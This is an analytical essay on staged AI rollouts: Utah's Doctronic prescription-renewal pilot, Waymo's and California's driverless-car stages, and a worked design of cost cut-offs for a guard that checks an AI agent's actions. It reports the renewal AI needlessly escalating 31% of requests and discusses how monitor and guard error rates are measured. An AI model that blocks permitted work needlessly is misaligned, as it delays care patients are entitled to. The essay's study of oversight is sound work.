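Utah has written the stage sizes of a canary rollout into a contract. An AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic renews prescriptions for drugs that patients already take. At first a physician approves each renewal, and later the system is meant to act without that approval. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the country to give an AI system a legal part in such decisions. Utah waived the laws that blocked the programme, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

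A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with the pharmacy records in Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

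### The phases in the agreement

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, the version the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months, can be extended once by up to 12 more, and covers 192 drugs.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
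| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | AI approval rate, physician agreement, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus requests by patients and pharmacists for a physician |
| Three | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The agreement specifies physician review for "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and sets no separate count for any medication class. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) gives the same interpretation. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, instead reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class, which would mean 2,250 prescriptions across the nine classes on the drug list.

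The sources also disagree about phase two reviews. The agreement requires a review of every decision, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. The director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so the requirement may have changed. If it has, physicians would check about 100 of the 1,000 patients' renewals.

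The agreement lists benchmarks but sets no target for any of them, and it has no rule for pausing the pilot after a given number of errors. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate.

In April, the state added a qualitative condition that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). Officials will judge whether it has done so when they see the results. This lets them respond to problems nobody foresaw, but outsiders can't check whether the system passed.

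Reaching 250 patients apparently doesn't trigger phase two by itself. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian press report from October, states that a physician still had to approve every renewal. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the system after nine months, or the state had extended phase one past that number.

### Results from the first five months

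In May, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Doctronic's own physicians then judged the decisions. The press accounts of the state's data sheet give percentages but not the number of cases.

The 91% and 97% figures both cover only the cases in which the system recommended renewal. The first physician agreed that renewal was appropriate in 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases in which the system recommended it.

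The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the renewals that the first physician had not approved. Those were 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, and the second physician sided with the AI on two-thirds of them, or 6% of the total. If two equally strict physicians had independently read every case, about as many decisions would have changed from approval to rejection as from rejection to approval, and both physicians would have approved only about 85% of the recommended renewals.

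If each patient's request is treated as a proposed action and the AI as the guard, a wrong renewal is a false allow and a needless escalation is a false block. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The table shows the published percentages applied to 1,000 requests, assuming the first physician's judgment is correct.

| | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated | Total |
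|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physician wanted more information or agreed with the escalation | 65 | 193 | 258 |
| Physician considered renewal appropriate or the escalation needless | 655 | 87 | 742 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

On this reading, the false-allow rate is 25% (65/258), the false-block rate is 12% (87/742), and the false omission rate is 9%. If a case counts as wrong only when neither physician approved it, false allows fall from 65 to 22, the false-allow rate falls to about 10%, and the false omission rate falls to 3%. The headline figure of 97% is therefore consistent with a system that misses about a tenth of the cases it should have escalated.

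If the results came from 250 requests, 180 would be recommended renewals. The first physician would have agreed with 164 of them, giving a two-sided 95% interval of roughly 86% to 95% for the agreement rate.

A false block does less harm in this pilot than in most of the earlier cases, because a physician can still renew the prescription. The delay can matter if the patient runs out of pills. According to TechTarget, the state considers overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more.

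Such tuning could also let more wrong renewals through, and the tuned system would be a new version. The agreement provides for regular updates but doesn't require the patient count to restart after each update.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of harm

Many disagreements involve no harm. For example, a physician may ask for a blood test that comes back normal, in which case the renewal would have been safe. The state therefore has Doctronic rate the risk in each disagreement. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that all rated cases fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

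But a physician could stop any wrong renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the absence of incidents is weaker evidence than the physicians' decisions, which show what the AI would have sent.

The opposite error is more worrying. The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney disease and the system doesn't find it elsewhere, the physician reading the file won't know about it either. Both approve, and the case counts as agreement.

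Rare serious harm would also barely change the agreement rate. If 1 renewal in 500 put the patient in danger and physicians caught every one, agreement would fall by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the six-point difference between one physician's opinion and two. An operator should count dangerous renewals separately, with their own limit, and use the agreement rate to measure how well the system follows ordinary practice.

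Some harm appears only after the renewal. The agreement requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but it sets no schedule for asking patients about their health afterwards. The only patient surveys it mentions come in phase three and measure satisfaction.

Doctronic's pre-launch evidence also measured agreement with clinicians. In a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-standing illness has developed. When physicians reviewed real renewals, the first reviewer agreed with 91%, so the treatment-plan score from urgent care was a poor predictor of agreement on renewals.

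### What the stages can exclude

If no patients were harmed, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after the 1,250 patients in the first two phases. At 1,000 renewals a month, a 0.24% rate would still mean two or three harmed patients every month.

Even these bounds are too favourable for a decision on phase three. At the escalation rate seen so far, and assuming one request each, only about 180 of the first 250 patients would receive a renewal recommended by the AI, which raises the bound on wrong renewals to 1.7%. Physicians can also prevent harm in phase one, so only phase two tests what happens when the prescription goes out before a physician reviews it. About 720 of the 1,000 patients in phase two would have an AI renewal. If none of them is harmed, the bound on the rate of harm is 0.4%.

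The bounds for individual drugs are much weaker. Those in the next table are calculated from all patients, assuming that they are spread evenly across the listed drugs and that none is harmed.

| | Patients after phase one | Upper bound | Patients after phase two | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All drugs | 250 | 1.2% | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| One of nine classes | 28 | 10% | 139 | 2.1% |
| The five drugs against blood clots | 6 or 7 | 35–39% | 32 or 33 | 9% |
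| One of 192 drugs | 1 or 2 | 78–95% | 6 or 7 | 35–39% |

Real patients won't be spread evenly across the drugs on the list. Common blood pressure drugs will have far more evidence than the table suggests, and rarely used drugs may have none. The list runs from vitamin supplements to apixaban, an anticoagulant that can cause serious bleeding, so a clean record made up mostly of supplement renewals would be almost no evidence that the AI can renew apixaban safely.

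The per-class rule that Politico described would have required 250 prescriptions in each class, lowering the bound for every class after phase one from about 10% to 1.2%. But it would have taken nine times as many reviews, and the rarer classes might not have reached 250 within the year. A design needing fewer reviews would keep the 250 for the list as a whole but hold the riskiest drugs in phase one until they had enough reviews of their own.

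Counting patients has one advantage over counting renewals, because renewals for the same patient share a medical history and so are not independent tests. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, says many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 renewals could come from fewer than 100 people.

In phase three, the evidence depends on how many renewals the system handles. The table assumes a 10% audit, a true error rate of 1 in 500 renewals, and reviewers who recognise every wrong renewal they check.

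| Renewals a month | Audited a month | Chance that a month's audit finds a wrong one | Upper bound after a year with none found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 18% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 86% | 0.025% |

At 1,000 renewals a month, the system would send out about 24 wrong ones a year, and the audit would be expected to find two or three of them. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% would take 30 months of audits that found no wrong renewals, or 60 months if the company audited 5% of renewals, the lower end of the agreed range.

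If renewals were spread evenly across all the drugs, a 10% audit at that volume would check about 31 renewals a year for the five anti-clotting drugs, which gives a bound of 9%. Physicians could instead check all 300 or so, which would lower the bound to 1% and add about 25 reviews a month to the existing 100.

Because the audit is monthly, a patient who receives a wrong renewal may take the drug for weeks before anyone reviews the case.

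### The request for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed it. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or poorly chosen drugs for months or years.

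The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that the pilot was still in phase one, in which a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. It added that it required monthly reports, could change or cancel the pilot, and had consulted several medical professionals before the launch. It invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates as they came in.

The state's answer is good for phase one, but it doesn't settle whether phase three would be safe, when at least 90% of the renewals would go unread. The board's second objection is also hard to test with the agreement's benchmarks. A patient can receive four reasonable 90-day renewals in a row and still end up on the wrong treatment for a year. Reviewing each renewal on its own could miss this, as with the sequences of acceptable steps by OpenAI's agent. The agreement guards against this by limiting the number of renewals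 without a visit, though it leaves the limit for each drug to the accepted standard of care.

The American College of Physicians (2026) shared the board's concern and wrote to it in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published earlier in *JAMA Health Forum*, had criticised the limited evidence before launch and the lack of any plan for independent evaluation or publication of Doctronic's findings.

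Since then, the state has published the five-month results, set up a joint working group with the board and begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare. An outside team also tested the system by attacking it and reported potential vulnerabilities. The office considers harm to typical users unlikely and notes that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The independent review would be most useful if it used information that Doctronic's physicians didn't have.

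### The dispute over health records

Critics wanted Doctronic to consult each patient's full health record. The pharmacy data it uses show which drugs a patient collected, but they don't reliably include lab results, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared three options. The state could require the record or a free telehealth appointment, encourage patients to agree to one of these, or change nothing.

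The office recommended encouraging patients to provide record access or make an appointment, but not requiring it. Doctronic would have to suggest one of these by the second visit and log the reason if the patient declined. The office argued that a strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. It also argued that patients can already get refills in other ways that rely on little information. Utah pharmacists, for instance, can give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber.

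That comparison is weaker than it seems. An emergency refill covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and the pharmacist may know the patient. The office acknowledges that past records are most informative for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

Its other argument was that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. But the same memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of useful records, and metformin and several statins are on the list. The memorandum also proposes new checks for drugs that stayed on the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any warning sign would send the request to a physician. They would also need a physician visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. The office wanted flecainide,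 a drug for irregular heartbeat, removed from the list.

Full records would improve the evidence as well as the decisions. Even if most patients declined to share theirs, reviewers could check the records of a random sample of consenting patients and count how often the records contradicted a renewal that both the AI and the physician had approved. Patients who consent may differ from those who don't, but reviewers would find some of the errors that the 91% and 97% figures can't show.

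By November, the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

### Later pilots in Utah

Utah used the same stage sizes in an agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but this time it also set thresholds. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 98% of the decisions. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 99%. Monthly reviews of random samples follow.

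To pass, Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Four in 250 gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the disagreement rate, and nine in 1,000 gives about 1.6%. Passing therefore doesn't show at 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2% or 1%. Excluding a 2% rate while still allowing four disagreements would take about 460 requests. The second threshold can also reject a good system, since one with a true disagreement rate of exactly 1% would fail slightly more than half the time.

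The Legion thresholds are still a clear improvement on Doctronic's agreement, because anyone with the counts can check the result. Doctronic's published figures would not meet the first Legion threshold, whether measured by one physician (91%) or by either of two (97%). The comparison is rough, because the two companies cover different drugs and may count agreement differently. It also doesn't show that Legion's system is safer, since a reviewer who approves nearly everything would help that system pass.

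In October 2026, the state approved three more health pilots. One of them, an app from Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals. It examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes from eight topical acne medicines. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 in weekly batches, then at least 10% of prescriptions every month. If none of the 500 patients came to harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 0.6%, more than twice the 0.24% for Doctronic's first two phases. Smaller stages are reasonable because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

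The second, August AI, renews existing prescriptions for stable adults. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the same order of review, with refills checked before they reach the patient in the early stage and afterwards in the later one. The third, Expect Fitness, drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists check the plans at first. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. The state has also agreed with two large health systems to test other AI tools. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme.

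## Driverless cars

Doctronic's first two stages could at best rule out a harm rate above about 1 in 400 patients. Driverless cars need a much lower limit, because human drivers cause so few deaths per mile. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. No company can test its cars long enough before release to show that they are at least that safe.

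### The miles needed

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, treated each mile as a trial that may or may not end in a death. The zero-failure formula then gives the distance the cars must cover without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers:

*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The other distances in the table come from the same report.

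| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show an improvement of 20% | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. For the last row, write *H* for the human death rate and λ for the cars' true rate, which is 20% lower. The distance is

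*n* = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ)]²

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, that chance would be only 50%. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles to detect, though it would save about 1,600 lives a year if every vehicle in the country had it.

Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic because they are based on a fixed, known death rate for human drivers. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a test that lasts for decades would end with an outdated benchmark.

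They recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. This means releasing cars before anyone can prove they are safe enough. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) covers the case for and against doing so. Cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but the backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

### The same problem in aircraft software

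Aviation engineers faced this limit decades earlier. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years of testing with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000.

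Developers may not reach a reliability target any faster by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last of the 23 would take 340,000 years.

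Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If all failure rates seem equally likely at first, a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without one. For 99% confidence that it will run the next million hours without a failure, it would first need to run about 99 million hours without one.

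Western aviation regulators therefore check whether developers followed good practice, rather than requiring statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*).

### Waymo's stages

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, first tested its cars with trained drivers who could take over. Between 2009 and 2015, the cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. That was too few miles to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers.

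Waymo then removed the driver one area at a time. It opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. In San Francisco, employees rode without a driver from March 2022, and Waymo began charging the public for driverless rides in August 2023. Employees also went first on motorways, riding in Phoenix from January 2024, and the public followed in three areas from November 2025.

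An employee stage limits who rides in the cars, and employees may report problems more readily than customers. This stage doesn't protect pedestrians or other drivers, who face the same risk per mile no matter who is riding.

According to EVMagz, the cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver by June 2025. A year later the total was 271.3 million, and the miles driven in Austin had grown from 3.2 million to 21.1 million.

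Waymo describes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company checks each new version of the software or hardware against acceptance criteria before release, and uses the crash record from these miles only afterwards, to test whether that process worked.

Simulation supplies some of the evidence that road miles can't. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

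### Which outcomes have enough data

Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences. The 95% confidence intervals are two-sided and treat the human rates as known.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Interval |
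|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

All three reductions are far too large to be due to chance. But there is much less evidence on serious injuries within each city. The last column of the next table gives the highest serious-crash rate consistent with the record, as a share of the human rate in that city.

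| City or area | Million miles | Serious crashes | Expected from human drivers | Upper bound, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 9.5 | 50% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 33 | 20% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 10 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 3.6 | 85% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 160% |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction for Atlanta, yet that record can't rule out a serious-crash rate well above the human one.

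The total of three serious crashes also depends on police reports. If Waymo can't get the report for a crash before it publishes, it marks the severity as unknown. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it shows the effect of replacing the average driver rather than a careful one. It covers city streets but not motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only roads mapped in advance.

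An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller benefit for less severe crashes. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers' rate in Austin, where it had driven very little by then.

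Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

That distance is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but reaching it would prove little by itself, because their figure assumes no deaths and Waymo's three serious crashes may include some. The required distance rises to 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. The national rate also includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets.

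### California's permit stages

Rules California adopted in 2026 make the usual order of testing a series of permit stages. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Each test stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles per stage, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

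These distances are too short to test safety statistically. The table shows what a stage could rule out if its vehicles had no crashes, using the human rates from Kalra and Paddock's report.

| Miles without a crash | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Compared with human crashes | Compared with human deaths |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 158 times | 27,500 times |
| 50,000 | 6,000 | 32 times | 5,500 times |
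| 500,000 | 600 | 3 times | 550 times |

A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have a 39% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reportable crash. A safety driver can prevent crashes in the first stage, so only the second stage tests the car alone.

The mileage is therefore better understood as a minimum amount of experience. Most of the evidence has to come from the safety case, which manufacturers must describe in their applications and the state may discuss with outside experts.

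The state can also revoke a permit if testing or operation poses an "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define this term, as another law firm, Covington, points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy Duty Deployment* (2026).

### Milder crashes as predictors

Because deaths are rare, evaluators can count milder events, which are far more common. Waymo's mileage already exceeds every distance in the injury column of Kalra and Paddock's table. But a low injury rate is evidence of a low death rate only if injury and death rates are linked in driverless cars as they are in human driving.

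In Waymo's figures, 58 of the 1,024 injury crashes in the human benchmark are serious (5.7%). At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. If the human ratio applied to Waymo, three or fewer serious crashes would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The milder crashes correctly indicated that the cars were safer, but the number of serious crashes estimated from them was off by a factor of about three. A probable reason is that the mix of crashes changed. Waymo reduced injury crashes at intersections by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes by only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up 17% of injury crashes in the human benchmark and 48% of Waymo's, and they may be less likely to cause serious harm.

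In this case the error was on the safe side. Another car might avoid most minor collisions but occasionally fail to recognise a pedestrian at high speed, and its low injury rate would make it look safer than it is. Nobody can yet check the link between injuries and deaths for Waymo's cars, because there have been too few deaths.

Developers also use warning signs that involve no crash, such as near misses or moments when a safety driver takes over. A major concern for Bishop and colleagues is how such measures relate to actual accidents. The operator of an AI agent has the same difficulty when using reversible mistakes to predict irreversible ones. If the agent's wrong payments are mostly duplicates that the bank returns, their number is a poor predictor of how often the agent will send money to a thief.

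### Building confidence from earlier safe operation

Conservative Bayesian inference is another way round the limit. The assessor states only a few prior beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior distribution that fits them, so the assessor does not have to justify a complete distribution of failure rates.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), an earlier version of Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's paper, applies the method to staged releases. The assessor asks how likely the next period of operation is to pass without an accident, rather than whether the accident rate is permanently below a fixed limit. If that probability is high enough, the fleet operates for that period, and the new record supports the next decision.

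The assessor has to state a probability θ that the cars are free of any fault that could cause the accident in question. If they aren't, they have some unknown accident rate *q* per mile. After *n* miles without an accident, the chance that the next *m* miles also pass without one is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)^(*n* + *m*)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)^*n*]

The conservative choice is the *q* that makes this chance as low as possible. A very high *q* would probably have caused an accident already, and a very low *q* is unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst value lies between them.

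Suppose θ is 90% and the fleet is about to drive five times as far as it has so far. At the worst *q*, a faulty fleet would have had a 69% chance of completing the past miles without an accident. Its chance over the past and future miles together, six times the distance, is 0.69⁶, or 10.8%. The result is

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.108) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) = 0.94

The assessor can therefore be at least 94% confident that the next stage will pass without an accident, the same figure as in the 2021 paper. The formula gives the other values in the table.

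| Next distance, compared with the past distance | Confidence if θ is 90% | If θ is 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| One tenth | 99.6% | 97% |
| The same | 97% | 83% |
| Five times | 94% | 65% |
| Ten times | 93% | 60% |

Much of the confidence comes from the prior. With θ at 90%, the assessor was already 90% confident before the cars had driven at all. If θ were zero, the method would guarantee nothing, however long the clean record. The method also approves a number of miles, not a length of time, so a fast-growing fleet reaches the limit sooner.

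It is hard to justify being 90% sure that the cars contain no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning undermines the established methods for verifying software. That belief is easier to justify for driverless metro trains or mining trucks, which do limited tasks in controlled places.

An assessor can instead state a prior belief that the accident rate is very low. Bishop and colleagues give an example with 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. The odds that the cars meet the target then start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. In the worst case, cars that miss the target miss it only slightly, so miles without a death are only weak evidence that the cars meet it. Even so, 69 million such miles, a quarter of the 275 million, raise the odds by the necessary factor of 2.1.

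The remaining 10% can greatly increase the overall risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system whose developers claim an accident risk of 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that they are wrong and the risk is really 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times the claim. But after 1,000 missions without an accident, the risk on the next one is at most about 4 in 100,000. This limit holds whatever the true risk would be if the developers were wrong.

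Aircraft certification can be understood in the same way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a regulator approving a new aircraft doesn't need enough evidence for its whole working life. It suggests that the evidence has to cover only the first six months, say, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six.

All of these calculations assume that accidents on different miles are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, without this assumption, conservative confidence at first grows as failure-free tests accumulate but can then peak and fall towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean that the tests were too similar to one another, rather than that the system is reliable.

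### New software and new cities

Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update or change in where the cars drive may invalidate earlier experience. But counting each version separately would leave very little evidence. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. If it updated the software weekly, a version's record of no serious crashes would rule out only serious-crash rates above about 0.75 per million miles, which is 3.6 times the human rate.

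Waymo defends pooling results across versions because it wants to measure how its cars have affected safety overall. Pooling is reasonable for that purpose, but the average can hide a bad update, as it can with OpenAI's coding agents.

Conservative Bayesian methods let an assessor give partial weight to evidence from an old version or area, based on how confident they say they are that the new one is no riskier. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this approach to software that changes after release.

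*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of a driverless car moving to a new area. Difficult situations make up 14% of driving scenarios in the old area and 9% in the new one, which supports 90% confidence that the new area is no riskier. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new area, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the car meets a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises this to 89.9%, and adding more from the old area barely raises it further. The remaining doubt is whether the two areas are comparable, and only more driving in the new area can reduce it.

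## Choosing thresholds and stage sizes: a worked design

An operator can derive stage sizes from the amount of harm it will accept, rather than starting from round numbers such as 250 patients or 50,000 miles. The example here is a wholesaler whose AI agent pays suppliers and corrects their accounts. The wholesaler and all its costs and error rates are invented.

The agent proposes 50,000 actions a week, each for a different invoice. A clerk currently checks them all, at $2 each. About 1 proposal in 2,000 is seriously harmful, typically a payment to the wrong account, and costs the company $5,000 if it runs. The company wants a guard to take over most of the checking and send only blocked actions to a clerk. It will accept at most 2 harmful actions that run per 100,000 proposals, or about 52 a year.

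### The guard's cut-off

Suppose the guard estimates the chance *p* that an action is harmful. Allowing the action costs *p* × *C*_harm on average. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_block, because a block is a mistake only if the action was harmless. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C*_block / (*C*_block + *C*_harm) = 2/5,002, or about 0.04%

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general form of this rule and warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Here, the clerk's check costs $2 for every blocked action, harmful or not, so strictly the cut-off is 2/5,000. This correction barely changes the cut-off because harm costs so much more than a check.

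The cut-off is lower than the base rate of 0.05%, so the guard has to block any action it has no information about. Letting everything run would cause an average of $2.50 of harm per action, more than the $2 cost of a check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a conceptual model in which unreviewed errors also cause further errors. It recommends reviewing everything if expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and leaving 78% of actions unreviewed if harm is a third of that cost. At the company's limit, the harm would be 10 cents per action.

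The cut-off should also vary with the amount at stake. Elkan gives the example of a fraudulent credit card payment, which costs the bank the whole amount if approved. For the invented agent, the cut-off would be 3.8% if a mistake cost $50 and 0.0004% if it cost $500,000. Nobody could check a guard's estimates at 0.0004%, since even ruling out a higher rate would take about 750,000 actions without harm.

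### When the estimates are wrong

The rule works only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that about 4 in 10,000 of the actions it rates at 0.04% are harmful. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that expected cost rises with any systematic bias in the estimates, in either direction. The cut-off here is so low that even a tiny bias matters. If the guard's estimates are 0.1 percentage points too low, it allows actions with a true risk of up to 0.14%, each of which saves a $2 check but costs up to $7 in expected harm. If the estimates are 0.04 percentage points too high, it blocks every action.

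Language models are far less accurate than that at estimating how often they are wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and inferred each model's confidence from how often it passed a decision to a person. The models were right 75–80% of the time on average, but their inferred confidence ranged from 76% to 97%.

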